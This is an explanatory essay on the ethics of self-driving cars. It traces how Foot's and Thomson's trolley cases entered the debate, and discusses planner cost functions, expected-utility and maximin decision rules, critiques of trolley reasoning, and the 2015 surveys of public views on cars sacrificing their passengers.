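# Moral pluralism and social acceptability in the ethics of self-driving cars

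## What does a self-driving car decide, and how did the trolley problem enter the debate?

A self-driving car's software steers, brakes and accelerates without a person at the controls. The ethics of self-driving cars concerns how that software should treat everyone its driving affects: passengers, people in other vehicles, and vulnerable road users, meaning pedestrians, cyclists and others in traffic without a vehicle's protection. Much of the early writing dealt with crashes in which the car must hit somebody, but the same question also arises in ordinary driving.

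Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist on a two-lane road while a van approaches in the other lane. The car can stay behind at cycling speed, pass close to the cyclist within its own lane, or move out over the centreline, which gives the cyclist more room and the van less. Staying behind protects the cyclist but delays the passengers. The close pass avoids the delay but increases the risk to the cyclist, and the wide pass shifts some of that risk to the people in the van and the car. Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. A slow pass gives everyone longer to react but also keeps the car beside the cyclist for longer.

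The transport researcher Noah Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, gave this manoeuvre as an example of an ethical decision that drivers make without noticing. He counted it as ethical because "any activity that transfers risk from one person to another involves ethics". The cycling news site road.cc reported that Google's self-driving car gave cyclists extra space when it detected them in the lane. A car's ethics policy is the set of rules or weights that determine how it treats all these people's interests. A car has such a policy even if its manufacturer never wrote one down under that name, because it still leaves some particular gap beside the cyclist.

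### How the software picks a path

AI Engineer, which runs a conference for software developers, divides the job of driving into three parts in its summary of a Waymo talk. Perception identifies what is around the car now, such as a cyclist ahead, a van or a line on the road. Prediction forecasts what each of them will do next. Planning chooses the car's turns, acceleration and steering for the next few seconds, and the part of the system that does this is called the planner.

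The car makes these decisions from uncertain estimates, because its sensors have limited range, parked vehicles block the view, and the scene changes while the computer is still processing the last reading. In *The folly of trolleys*, Roff (2018) described the partially observed Markov decision process, the mathematical model she thought self-driving cars would most likely use. In this model, the system cannot fully observe the true state of the world, so it assigns probabilities to the possible states. It then takes an action, gets new readings, revises the probabilities and acts again. Passing a cyclist is therefore a long series of small decisions, and the car can drop back halfway through if the van turns out to be faster than predicted.

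To compare paths, a planner needs a cost function, a formula that scores each possible path so that the planner can take the one with the lowest score. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, wrote down what he called a primitive form:

$$f(X) = \sum_{x \in X} s(x)\,P(x \mid X)$$

Here *X* is the set of possible outcomes of one path, *s(x)* is the severity of outcome *x*, and *P(x | X)* is its probability if the car takes that path. The formula multiplies each severity by its probability and adds up the results. A working planner would add other terms, such as delay and passenger comfort.

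We can illustrate this with invented numbers for the car behind the cyclist. A collision with the cyclist counts as 10 units of harm and a collision with the van as 6, and we add up the harm over 100,000 such encounters.

| Path | Collisions with cyclist | Collisions with van | Charge for delay | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 0.5 (cost 5) | 0 | 20 | 25 |
| Pass close, inside the lane | 4 (cost 40) | 1 (cost 6) | 0 | 46 |
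| Pass wide, over the centreline | 1 (cost 10) | 3 (cost 18) | 0 | 28 |

The car stays behind. If the weight for delay rises from 20 to 30, the wide pass has the lowest total, 28 against 35. If a collision with the van then counts as 16 instead of 6, perhaps because it would also hurt the car's own passengers, staying behind has the lowest total again. Of the two passes, the close one now has the lower total, 56 against 58. Only the weights changed, not the probabilities. Goodall thought the outcomes and their probabilities were the hardest part of the formula technically, and the severities the hardest morally.

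*The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) describes a series of patents from Google and later Waymo in which the car adds up penalties for each action, each one a magnitude multiplied by a probability. The penalties include risks to pedestrians and other road users, but the patents do not specify who sets the magnitudes or how. Another Google patent describes a car that shifts within its lane away from a truck on one side, even though this brings it closer to a small car on the other.

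Engineers can write such weights and rules by hand, such as leaving a set distance beside a bicycle or crossing the line only if the road is clear for a set number of seconds. The systems of 2025 and 2026 learn much more of their driving from data. In an end-to-end system, engineers train a single model to turn sensor readings into a planned path, adjusting its internal numbers until its driving matches good examples or earns high scores. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes an earlier Waymo research model, EMMA, that went straight from camera data to planned paths. Its developers thought it had trouble with spatial reasoning and needed too much computing power for real use. Waymo kept refining the approach, and the newsletter reports that models trained end to end now control both Waymo's commercial fleet and Tesla's cars.

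Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three learned components that share one underlying model. The Driver drives, the Simulator supplies situations to practise in, and the Critic evaluates the driving and looks for weaknesses. Waymo (2026) reports billions of virtual miles of this practice, including scenes such as a vehicle coming the wrong way down the road. A personal write-up of the 2025 post, bengravell's *Waymo AI*, notes that a separate safety validator, which is presumably not learned, checks the Driver's output. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks, because even the best models still hallucinate.

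With hand-written rules, someone reading the code could find the number that sets the gap a car leaves beside a bicycle. In a learned system, the gap depends on the training examples and the scores, so engineers set part of the ethics policy when they choose what to reward. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) describes a test similar to the scene above, in which a simulated car follows a cyclist on a two-lane road with dense oncoming traffic. Without ethical constraints, the learned system began to overtake as soon as it had steered off a collision course, and left an uncomfortably small gap. The version with ethical constraints stayed behind the cyclist for the whole run.

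### Where the trolley cases come from

The cases that came to dominate the debate are much older than self-driving cars and had nothing to do with transport policy. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, the British philosopher Philippa Foot (1967) imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only choose which of two tracks it takes. Five workmen are on one track and one is on the other, and the tram will kill whoever is on the track he picks. Foot compared the driver with a judge facing rioters who threaten to kill five hostages unless he produces a culprit for a crime. The judge can save the hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Foot assumed that the driver should steer towards the one workman, and that most people would be appalled if the judge framed the innocent man. She wanted to know why the cases seem different when both exchange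 one life for five.

One answer was the doctrine of double effect, which Catholic writers used in arguments about abortion. It holds that a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect even though it would be wrong to aim at it. The judge aims at the innocent man's death, while the driver only foresees the workman's. Foot came to prefer another explanation, that negative duties not to injure others are generally stricter than positive duties to help them. The driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as he can. The judge would be injuring someone in order to help others. To separate the two explanations, Foot imagined a hospital that could save five patients by making a gas whose fumes would kill a sixth patient in another room. Making the gas still seems wrong even though nobody aims at that death, which supports her account.

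Foot knew the certainty was artificial. She remarked that in real life the man on the track might find a foothold on the side of the tunnel and cling on. She set this uncertainty aside to test the principle.

The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson gave the puzzle its name in *Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem* (1976). In Thomson (1985), *The Trolley Problem*, the driver has fainted and a bystander next to a switch can either do nothing and let five people die, or turn the trolley and kill one. Foot's distinction seems to rule out turning the trolley, yet Thomson thought that the bystander may do so. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. Everyone Thomson asked said that this would be wrong, though it would also kill one person to save five.

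Thomson's explanation was that the bystander redirects an existing threat onto fewer people, and does so by turning a trolley, which does not in itself violate anyone's rights. Shoving a man off a bridge does violate his rights, even if he lands unhurt. Thomson was less convinced by the simpler idea that the pusher wrongly uses a person as a means. She objected with a case in which the side track loops back towards the five, so that only the one man's body stops the trolley from reaching them. The bystander now needs him there too, but Thomson thought it would still be permissible to throw the switch.

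Popular accounts of the trolley problem often describe just one tragic choice. Lillehammer points out in *The Trolley Problem*, an essay collection that shares its title with Thomson's article, that the problem is to explain why two choices with the same harms receive different verdicts. Those verdicts were never entirely settled. Thomson herself first held that the bystander may throw the switch, but eventually decided that the bystander may not.

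### How the cases reached cars

In *The Ethics of Autonomous Cars*, an essay for The Atlantic, the philosopher Patrick Lin (2013) introduced general readers to the work of Foot and Thomson. He retold the switch and footbridge cases to argue that counting lives is not enough, because it may also matter whether one kills or lets die, and whether one intends a death or only foresees it. People forgive a driver who swerves badly in a split second, but Lin argued that programmers bear more responsibility for what the car does because they have time to think. They must also give the car instructions for every situation they can foresee, however unlikely.

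Goodall also wrote, in his paper on crashes, that the logic behind a car's choice may be months or years old when the crash happens. His example, adapted from the psychologist Gary Marcus, puts the car on a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash involving only the car. It can hit the bus head-on, which causes a moderate crash involving both vehicles. Or it can try to squeeze past, which will probably end in a severe crash with the bus but has a small chance of avoiding a crash.

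That example has three options and uncertain outcomes, but later versions were often simpler. *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) retells the bridge case with two options and a definite result for each. It defines a trolley case for cars as one in which the car must choose between two actions, it knows the consequences of both, the actions distribute benefits and burdens over at least two parties, and neither action can satisfy everyone's interests. In a standard example, the car either kills five pedestrians or swerves and kills its passenger. Researchers later asked the public about such choices, most famously in an online survey called the Moral Machine, while other writers disputed whether the cases were relevant to cars.

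### Disagreement, uncertainty and acceptance

The debate uses several terms that are easy to confuse. Moral pluralism is the view that several moral values matter and none reduces to the others. Goodall noted that a car that minimised the cost of injuries would, if it had to hit one of two motorcyclists, pick the one wearing a helmet. A pluralist can agree that less injury is better and still count the unfairness to the careful rider as a separate objection. Moral disagreement means that people hold different moral views. For example, one neighbour thinks the car should cross the centreline to give a cyclist room, and another thinks it should not put the van's driver at risk.

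A single person can also be unsure which moral theory or principle is right, even when they know all the facts. This is called moral uncertainty. An engineer could have every probability in the table above and still not know whether to aim for the lowest total harm or to cap the risk to any one person. Empirical uncertainty, by contrast, means not knowing the facts. Keeling's example is a car near a crossing that must decide how hard to brake when it is uncertain whether a pedestrian will step into the road. Better sensors would help reduce this empirical uncertainty, but they wouldn't resolve the engineer's moral uncertainty.

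Acceptance is what people actually tolerate, use or buy. If passengers keep ordering rides from a service whose cars pass cyclists closely, they accept it in this sense. Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *Ethical considerations and moral implications of autonomous vehicles and unavoidable collisions*, treat public acceptance as a condition for getting any of the technology's benefits, since people have to be willing to use it. Social acceptability is whether the people affected by a policy could be expected to live with it. In the example, those people include the cyclists, even though they didn't order a ride. Studies mostly measure social acceptability by people's stated attitudes.

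Neither of these shows that a policy is right. Passengers may be content with close passes because somebody else carries the risk, and a majority in a survey can be wrong. Roff argues that experiments presenting people with moral dilemmas reveal what those people think, which may differ from what morality requires. Public rejection does not show that a policy is wrong either. Goodall, drawing on Lin, suggested that society might refuse cars that cut deaths overall if more cyclists died. Whether society would be right to refuse them is a moral question that cannot be answered by counting the objectors.

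## What do trolley cases establish about how a car should decide?

Critics attacked the comparison between cars and trolleys soon after it caught on. Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, argued that the two problems differ in who decides, how much responsibility matters and what the decider knows. De Freitas, Anthony and colleagues (2020), in *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas*, called arguments about such dilemmas "too contrived to be of practical use" and wanted engineers and policymakers to disregard them. Keeling, who had read an early version of that paper, sorted the criticism into four arguments and answered each one. In his view, a trolley case helps people find out which features of an act matter morally, even if no car ever faces one.

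### Such crashes will not happen

The first argument runs as follows:

1. Trolley cases bear on dilemmas in which somebody gets hurt whatever the car does, and the car has to choose who.
2. Self-driving cars will not meet such dilemmas.
3. Therefore trolley cases have no bearing on how to program self-driving cars.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, whom Keeling answers at several points, gave another reason to believe the second premise, besides the rarity of such crashes. A trolley case needs both a crash that the car cannot avoid and a choice about who gets hurt. These rarely occur together on the road, because a car going too fast to stop has little control over where it goes.

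A rough calculation shows how far this is true. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead and the car immediately brakes at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. From 30 km/h, it stops in about 5 metres. From 100 km/h, it needs 55 metres, so it hits the pedestrian at about 80 km/h. If it used all its grip to steer instead, it could move less than two metres sideways before reaching the pedestrian.

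At a range of speeds in between, the car can choose. At 70 km/h it can brake and hit the pedestrian at about 36 km/h, or forgo braking and swerve a whole lane. Unlike in a trolley case, neither option means certain death. The pedestrian may well survive the slower collision, and nobody knows in advance how a swerve at 70 km/h will end.

Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, proposes the simple rule that a car should brake in such situations. Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, argues that a swerve endangers people the sensors may have missed and can end in a loss of control. The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping already comes close to this rule. It allows a swerve only if the swerve is at least as safe as braking for everyone, causes no collision with another road user, and doesn't force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard.

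A car that always brakes and never swerves still follows an ethical policy. If it can't stop in time for five pedestrians in its lane, it will hit them even if only one person is beside the lane. Hölzer defends this partly on moral grounds, arguing that the people in the next lane have usually obeyed the rules and did not create the danger. Anthony and De Freitas (2019), in *Why the "trolley problem" is the wrong way to think about AVs*, also thought forced choices unlikely, but they accepted that engineers may teach cars to put more effort into detecting and avoiding pedestrians than parked cars. They called that an ethical choice too, but said it fits the way people learn to drive.

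Keeling grants the second premise but replies that the argument also needs a further premise, that a case bears on design only if cars will meet it, and that this premise is false. He compares trolley cases with the ideal gas law, *PV = nRT*, which relates a gas's pressure and volume to its amount and temperature. The law describes a gas whose particles take up no space and lose no energy when they collide. No such gas exists, yet the law predicts the behaviour of many real gases well. Similarly, a trolley case leaves out most of a situation's details to show whether one property of an act, such as killing someone rather than letting them die, makes a moral difference.

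This defeats the argument as it stands, because a rare or even impossible case can still expose a bad principle. But the comparison with physics is weaker than it looks. Physicists can find where the gas law breaks down by measuring real gases, whereas nobody can measure the wrongness of a real crash. Anyone who applies a verdict from an ideal case to a real one therefore has to argue that the differences between the cases don't affect the verdict.

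### The skidding motorcyclist

Keeling illustrates how he would use the cases by arguing against the view that avoiding harm is all that matters. He starts from Foot's tram driver and a surgeon who could use one patient's organs to save five others. Both could save five people by killing one, but most people think that only the driver may do so. If avoiding harm were all that mattered, both would be required to kill the one.

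Keeling's second example is closer to traffic. A motorcyclist is skidding across the road towards a crowd on the pavement. If the car brakes, he slides into the pedestrians and they die. If the car accelerates into him, the impact kills him but deflects the skid, and the pedestrians are unharmed. A car programmed only to minimise harm would have to ram him. Keeling thinks the car may brake, because a duty to kill the motorcyclist would be too demanding. Something besides the amount of harm must therefore matter, and he suggests it is the difference between doing harm and allowing it.

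In the passage their critic quotes, De Freitas and his co-authors called avoiding harm the "main safety goal" of any driver. Someone can believe that and still think it wrong to ram a motorcyclist, so they did not quite hold the view he refutes. His objection does apply to Goodall's primitive cost function, which multiplies the severity of each harm by its probability and adds up the results. That function would favor ramming the motorcyclist if doing so gave the lowest total, unless someone changed the severities to reflect how each harm comes about.

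The example also changes two things at once. Ramming the motorcyclist kills him directly, and it uses his body to stop the skid, much as the footbridge case uses the large man to stop the trolley. Suppose the car could nudge an empty trailer into the gap, so that the motorcyclist slides away from the crowd and kills one person standing elsewhere. The car would still cause a death, but it wouldn't use anyone as a barrier. People who reject the ramming but accept the trailer probably object to using a person as a means, while those who reject both seem to object to doing harm as such. Keeling's version can't separate these two explanations, though it needs only one of them to be right.

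A defender of harm reduction can also reply that the certainty in the example is hard to believe. If the skid really had a 20% chance of killing four pedestrians, braking would lead to 0.8 expected deaths and ramming to about one, so a car designed only to minimize expected harm would also brake. Readers who approve of braking may do so because they know that such predictions are often wrong.

The second reply is about timing. Nyholm and Smids mention that minimising expected deaths may seem more fitting when people plan a car's behaviour in advance than when they judge a driver's reaction to an emergency. Someone who didn't know whether they would be the motorcyclist or one of the crowd would be more likely to survive with a car that rams. But motorcyclists know that they ride, and they could reasonably object to a policy that singles them out. The example gives good reason to doubt that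 only harm matters, at least to people who still share Keeling's judgement when they take the stipulated certainty seriously.

### Real crashes involve risk and responsibility

The second argument allows that imaginary cases can be useful, but holds that these ones leave out too much:

1. In a trolley case the chooser knows what each act will lead to, and nobody asks who is responsible for the danger.
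2. In a real crash the car has only probabilities, and responsibility matters.
3. These differences call for another kind of moral reasoning.
4. Therefore verdicts about trolley cases are of little or no use for real crashes.

Nyholm and Smids imagined a heavy truck leaving its lane and heading for a self-driving car with five passengers. The collision would kill all five unless the car swerved onto the pavement, where it would kill an elderly pedestrian. This resembles a trolley case, but the details they add make the outcomes uncertain. The car can only estimate the truck's weight, speed and path, and the truck's driver may brake or steer back. The road may be slippery. The passengers' chances of survival depend on their age, their health and whether they are wearing seat belts, and the pedestrian may jump out of the way.

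Nyholm and Smids also objected that trolley cases leave out responsibility. They drew on the philosopher Allen Wood, who pointed out that the law forbids bystanders to meddle with railway switches and would hold them criminally responsible for any deaths. They thought Wood went too far in dismissing trolley cases altogether. But they argued that, for cars, people have to settle who must prevent harm beforehand and who must answer for it afterwards, whether that is the maker, the user or the society that lets the cars onto its roads.

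Keeling answers that a factor shown to matter in a trolley case still matters when other factors are present. If killing someone differs morally from letting them die, the difference remains when responsibility matters too. A counterexample to the view that only harm matters also still holds, because further relevant factors would be more evidence against that view. *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* adds that critics who call the cases unrealistic must identify differences that prevent verdicts about them from guiding decisions about real crashes.

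Keeling's answer works when factors simply add up, but responsibility can also change how another factor applies. Suppose the motorcyclist is skidding because the self-driving car cut across him a moment earlier. If the car now brakes and the pedestrians die, it has done more than allow their deaths, because its own mistake caused the skid. Its position is closer to that of Foot's tram driver, who will kill somebody on either track. The verdict on the original case therefore no longer settles this one, even though the scene on the road looks the same.

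The dispute about risk needs some mathematics. Nyholm and Smids called reasoning about risk "categorically different" from reasoning about known outcomes, and Keeling used the standard model of choice under risk to locate the difference. The model has four parts:

- **Worlds**, written *ω₁* to *ωₙ*, are the ways things might be. Exactly one of them is actual, but the car does not know which.
- **Acts** are the options open to the car. Each act *a* leads to some outcome *a(ω)* in each world.
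- **Utility**, *u*, is a number for the moral value of an outcome.
- **Credence**, *cr*, is the car's degree of belief that a given world is the actual one, from 0 to 1.

The best-known rule for combining them tells the car to choose the act with the highest expected utility:

$$EU(a)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} cr(\omega_i)\,u\big(a(\omega_i)\big)$$

In an example with invented numbers, a car approaches a crossing where a pedestrian will either step out or wait. Braking causes a delay with a utility of −1 either way, so its expected utility is −1. Driving on has a utility of 0 if the pedestrian waits and −1,000 if they step out. If the car's credence that they will step out is *p*, the expected utility of driving on is −1,000*p*. The car should therefore brake whenever *p* is above one in a thousand.

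In a trolley case there is no uncertainty about which world is actual, so one credence is 1, the others are 0, and the sum reduces to a single utility. Keeling concludes that trolley cases bear only on the utility function, by helping to identify what it should respond to, such as harm, fairness or responsibility. Risky cases also require combining utilities across worlds, but the car needs utilities before it can combine them. Keeling defines outcomes to include how they came about, so the function can assign different values to killing a pedestrian and letting one die.

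The value we give a certain harm may not carry over to a small risk of that harm. Nyholm and Smids conjectured, without a survey, that many people would refuse to hit the pedestrian if it was certain to kill him, but might accept a 1% chance of killing him to save the five passengers. Even if they are right, this pattern doesn't require a new kind of reasoning. We can count each death the car allows as 1 unit of harm and a death it causes as *k* units. Staying in lane then counts as 5 units, and the car should swerve only if the expected harm from swerving is lower.

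| Value of *k* | Swerve is certain to kill | 10% chance of killing | 1% chance of killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8, so stay | 0.8, so swerve | 0.08, so swerve |
| 100 | 100, so stay | 10, so stay | 1, so swerve |
| 1,000 | 1,000, so stay | 100, so stay | 10, so stay |

The first two rows fit the conjecture, at least for the 1% chance, using a fixed utility for each kind of death, which supports Keeling. But all three rows have the same verdict for the trolley case in the first column and different verdicts for the risks. The verdict that the car must not swerve when doing so is certain to kill shows only that *k* is greater than 5, which leaves the 10% and 1% cases open.

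Some moral views do not fit in the table. For someone who believes killing an innocent person is wrong whatever the benefit, no finite *k* is large enough. An infinite *k* would forbid every act with any chance of killing someone, including driving. They need another principle about which risks are small enough to impose, and trolley cases cannot test that principle because they contain no small risks.

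Nyholm and Smids also asked why imposing a risk can be wrong even if nothing bad happens. Suppose a car has a 10% chance of killing a cyclist as it passes her, but she rides on unhurt. Keeling could count her exposure to danger as part of the outcome and give it a negative value. That would keep the model intact, but a trolley case could not help anyone choose the value, because every probability in it is 0 or 1.

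People's judgements may not follow expected utility either. Roff cites the Allais paradox as a reason to distrust moral intuitions as data. In the paradox, many people choose a certain prize over a gamble with a higher average payout and a small chance of nothing, but prefer the riskier gamble when neither option is certain. If people also give special weight to certainty when lives are at stake, their answers to trolley cases, where the outcomes are certain, will be a poor guide to what they think about risks.

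A recent defence of the cases also has trouble with risk. In *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2025), the book that Hölzer reviews, Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair treat the trolley problem as a laboratory of the mind and set aside situations in which a death is very unlikely. Hölzer objects that this excludes what a regulator most needs to know, including how much probabilities matter and how to compare injuries of different severity. Paulo and Kirchmair themselves write that "probabilities matter" when they give policy advice. Keeling's reply shows that trolley cases are relevant to risky decisions, but applying their verdicts to a small risk requires a principle about risk that the cases don't contain.

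### Cars cannot deliberate that way

The third argument is about engineering:

1. Answers drawn from trolley cases take the form of explicit rules.
2. The behaviour of modern self-driving cars comes from trained networks, which do not look up explicit rules.
3. Therefore the cars cannot act on those answers.

Keeling accepts this as decisive against one use of trolley cases, in what he calls collision optimisation algorithms. These take a description of an unavoidable crash and return the acts that the car may perform. His example comes from the philosopher Derek Leben, whose algorithm works out each person's chance of survival under each act, finds the lowest chance for each act, and picks the act whose lowest chance is highest. This is a maximin rule, because it maximises the minimum:

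$$\max_{a}\;\min_{j}\; s_j(a)$$

Here *s_j(a)* is person *j*'s chance of surviving if the car performs act *a*. Suppose braking gives a pedestrian a 30% chance and the passenger 95%, while swerving gives the pedestrian 99% and the passenger 60%. The lowest chance is 30% if the car brakes and 60% if it swerves, so the car swerves.

The rule protects whoever is worst off, however many others it puts at greater risk. One act might leave one person with a 20% chance of survival and five others with 90%, while another leaves all six with 25%. The algorithm picks the second, although this raises the expected number of deaths from 1.3 to 4.5.

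The algorithm also needs information that a car is unlikely to have. Keeling sees no reason to assume that the car will know how many people are involved, let alone each person's chance of survival, and Hölzer confirms that current systems cannot always count the people in front of them. In the first example, the sensors might miss a child who would be safe if the car braked but would have only a 10% chance of survival if it swerved. The car would then swerve, although by the algorithm's own standard it should brake.

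Keeling then distinguishes this kind of algorithm from another use of the cases. A decision procedure, such as Leben's algorithm, is a method for deciding what to do. A criterion of rightness explains what makes an act right, whether or not anyone uses it to decide. Utilitarians have long drawn this distinction. They can believe that acts are right because they increase well-being and still advise people to act from gratitude or kindness, because people who constantly calculate might do more harm.

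His example of a possible criterion is the Principle of Permissible Harm, which the philosopher Frances Kamm developed from many variations on the trolley problem. Roughly, it allows a killing when the same event kills one person and saves a larger number, but forbids killing someone merely as a means to that rescue. It therefore allows turning the trolley, which saves the five and kills the one in a single event, but not pushing the man off the footbridge, which uses his death to bring about the rescue.

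Paulo and Kirchmair invented a traffic version of the footbridge case, in which an empty self-driving car with failed brakes is about to hit five pedestrians. The only way to stop it is to steer a very small car with one passenger into its path. Kamm's principle forbids this too. The principle can be useful even if the car does not reason about means and ends. Keeling wants engineers, philosophers and the people affected to consult such principles while they design the car. A design team that accepted Kamm's principle might never let the car's planner use an occupied vehicle as a barrier.

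Himmelreich warned in 2018 that ethicists working with explicit rules and engineers working with neural networks might lose touch with each other. Since then, learned planners have moved from research into commercial fleets, which makes his warning a stronger objection to algorithms like Leben's. Such an algorithm would need a step where the software lists the car's options and selects one. A system trained end to end may have no such step, though engineers could still add a separate check on its output.

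The same change makes Keeling's use of the cases more relevant. Roff pointed out that engineers would have to put a learning system through trolley-like situations hundreds or thousands of times and specify in advance which response counts as right. "Unless one already knows the right answer, the math cannot help", she wrote. She meant this as an argument against the trolley framing, but if a learned system cannot discover the right answer by itself, its designers need a criterion before they decide what to reward.

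A learned system does make it harder to know whether the criterion had any effect. A reward that penalises collisions by severity treats a death the car causes the same as one it fails to prevent, unless somebody labels them differently. LaCroix (2022) notes in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* that crashes are also rare in the training data. Engineers can't tell from the code what policy the car has learned, so they have to test how it behaves, and they may be tempted to use a set of dilemmas as the test.

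Some researchers have proposed using the public's answers to accident dilemmas, including those collected by the Moral Machine, as a moral benchmark. LaCroix argues that this would be a category mistake. In machine learning, a benchmark consists of a dataset and a metric, such as a collection of labelled photographs and the share that a system labels correctly. A high score on the moral benchmark would show that the system agrees with the average respondent, but not that the respondent was right. LaCroix worries that people will overlook this difference as the benchmark becomes established, and that companies will call a car ethical because it scores well.

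The argument creates some difficulty for Keeling too. LaCroix holds that a thought experiment supports only a conditional conclusion about what explains your intuitions if they follow a certain pattern. On that view, the motorcyclist case can show that harm is not all that matters, but only to people who already think the car may brake. Keeling needs the intuition that it may brake to be evidence about morality, and he gives little argument that it is, beyond the fact that most people share the intuition in the classic cases.

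LaCroix overstates the point, however, in claiming that moral dilemmas have no right answer by design. Foot chose the judge who frames an innocent man because nearly everyone would condemn him, and her argument starts from that verdict. Dilemmas can also serve harmlessly as tests once people have settled on a policy by other means. Engineers can then check whether the car follows the policy, for example by simulating the microcar case and seeing whether the planner leaves the passenger alone. LaCroix allows for something like this, noting that dilemmas could validate a system if the correct moral theory were already known. Passing such a test would show that the car does what its designers decided, but people could still dispute the decision.

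### The question is political

The last argument comes from Himmelreich:

1. A policy for self-driving cars needs broad acceptance in society.
2. People disagree deeply about moral principles, so many will reject any principle drawn from trolley cases.
3. Therefore society needs a compromise between people's values, and a moral answer to trolley cases cannot provide one.

Himmelreich, quoted by Keeling, wrote that "what we in fact face is a social choice". Social choice is the study of rules for combining many people's rankings into one collective ranking. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* restates the worry in legal terms. A philosopher testing the doctrine of double effect can ignore how a court would treat someone who pushes a stranger off a bridge, but anyone deciding how cars should drive in San Francisco or Guangzhou has to consider the law.

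Keeling agrees that a policy needs broad acceptance, but denies that acceptance is enough. He thinks people's rankings can't determine the right policy by themselves, because if their combined rankings favoured a vicious policy, there would still be a moral reason to reject it. And if killing is worse than letting die, that counts in favour of a car that respects the difference, even in a society that does not care about it.

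Keeling also denies that people will reject a policy because it rests on moral argument. He points out that nearly everyone accepts laws against theft and murder, which rest partly on such arguments. This comparison is less convincing, because people accept the law against murder when they already agree that murder is wrong, whereas they disagree about whether a car should swerve into one person to save five. Keeling shows that moral reasons belong in the debate, but he doesn't show who may impose a principle on people who reject it. Nyholm and Smids expected the answer to come from negotiation among citizens, lawyers, engineers, manufacturers and others. Trolley cases can give those people something to argue about and a reason to reject some proposals.

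### From a relevant factor to a number

A design team can use the cases in this way long before a car reaches the road. The team can check whether a proposed cost function would make the car ram the motorcyclist, or hit the rider with a helmet instead of the one without. If it would, they can ask what the function has left out. The cases suggest that this may be, for example, whether the car causes a harm or allows it, whether it uses someone as a means, or whether it punishes a person for being careful.

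To put a candidate into the cost function, the team has to give it a weight, *k*. If there are five people in the crowd, the verdict that the car may brake is consistent with any *k* of 5 or more. The team could try to narrow down *k* by adding pedestrians until the verdict changes. Someone who would ram the motorcyclist to save 50 people but not 49 has a *k* of about 50, provided they think deaths simply add up. Another person may change their mind at ten, and a third may never do so. All of them may answer differently if they learn that the motorcyclist was drunk, or that the car had cut him off. Foot's tram case can't narrow down *k*, because the driver kills somebody on either track and *k* multiplies both sides equally.

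A team that agreed on *k* would still have to get its probabilities from sensors, braking tests and crash records. It would also have to justify *k* to motorcyclists, who might ask why a few designers' reactions to an imaginary skid should decide how much danger they face.

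## What do surveys of accident dilemmas show about public moral views?

A design team that doesn't want to base *k* on its own reactions could ask the public. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015), published in Science the following year, reports six online surveys with 1,928 people in the United States. All the participants came from Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for money, and received 25 cents each.

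### The car people approve of and the car they would buy

In the first survey, 182 people considered a car that must either kill ten pedestrians or sacrifice its only passenger, and 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice the passenger. They also rated how manufacturers should program such cars, from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties). The median answer was 85. In a second survey, of 451 people, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of people the car could save.

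People answered differently when asked what they would buy. In the third survey, 259 people rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car, on a scale up to 100. When they imagined riding with a relative, the median was 50 for a car that would protect them both and 19 for a car that would sacrifice them both to save more pedestrians. They still rated the sacrifice as more moral than not. In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several algorithms. The algorithm that would kill its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for use in other people's cars and 33 for use in the respondent's own.

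The size of the gap depends on who is in the car. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) points out that people who imagined riding alone slightly preferred to buy the car that minimises deaths, and that most cars carry only one person.

Bonnefon and colleagues called the pattern a social dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but everyone is worse off if everyone acts selfishly. As an invented example, suppose each person has a lifetime chance of 1 in a million of being the passenger in a crash like the one above. Each crash involves ten pedestrians, so the average person's chance of being one of them is 10 in a million. The table gives your chance of dying in such a crash, per million.

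| | Other cars minimise deaths | Other cars protect their passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Your car minimises deaths | 1 | 11 |
| Your car protects you | 0 | 10 |

Buying the protective car lowers your risk by 1 in either column. But if everybody buys it, everybody's risk is 10 instead of 1.

Governments often solve social dilemmas by making cooperation compulsory, as with vaccinations for school. The last two surveys suggested that people would resist this approach for self-driving cars. Average support for a law enforcing the sacrifice was below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario. Among 393 people, the median likelihood of considering a purchase was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that the law might cause more deaths than it prevented by delaying the switch to safer cars. That could easily be true if forced choices are rare and human drivers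 crash often, but it assumes that people would act on their answers. The surveys took place in 2015, when hardly anyone had ridden in a self-driving car, and the researchers warned that attitudes might not last.

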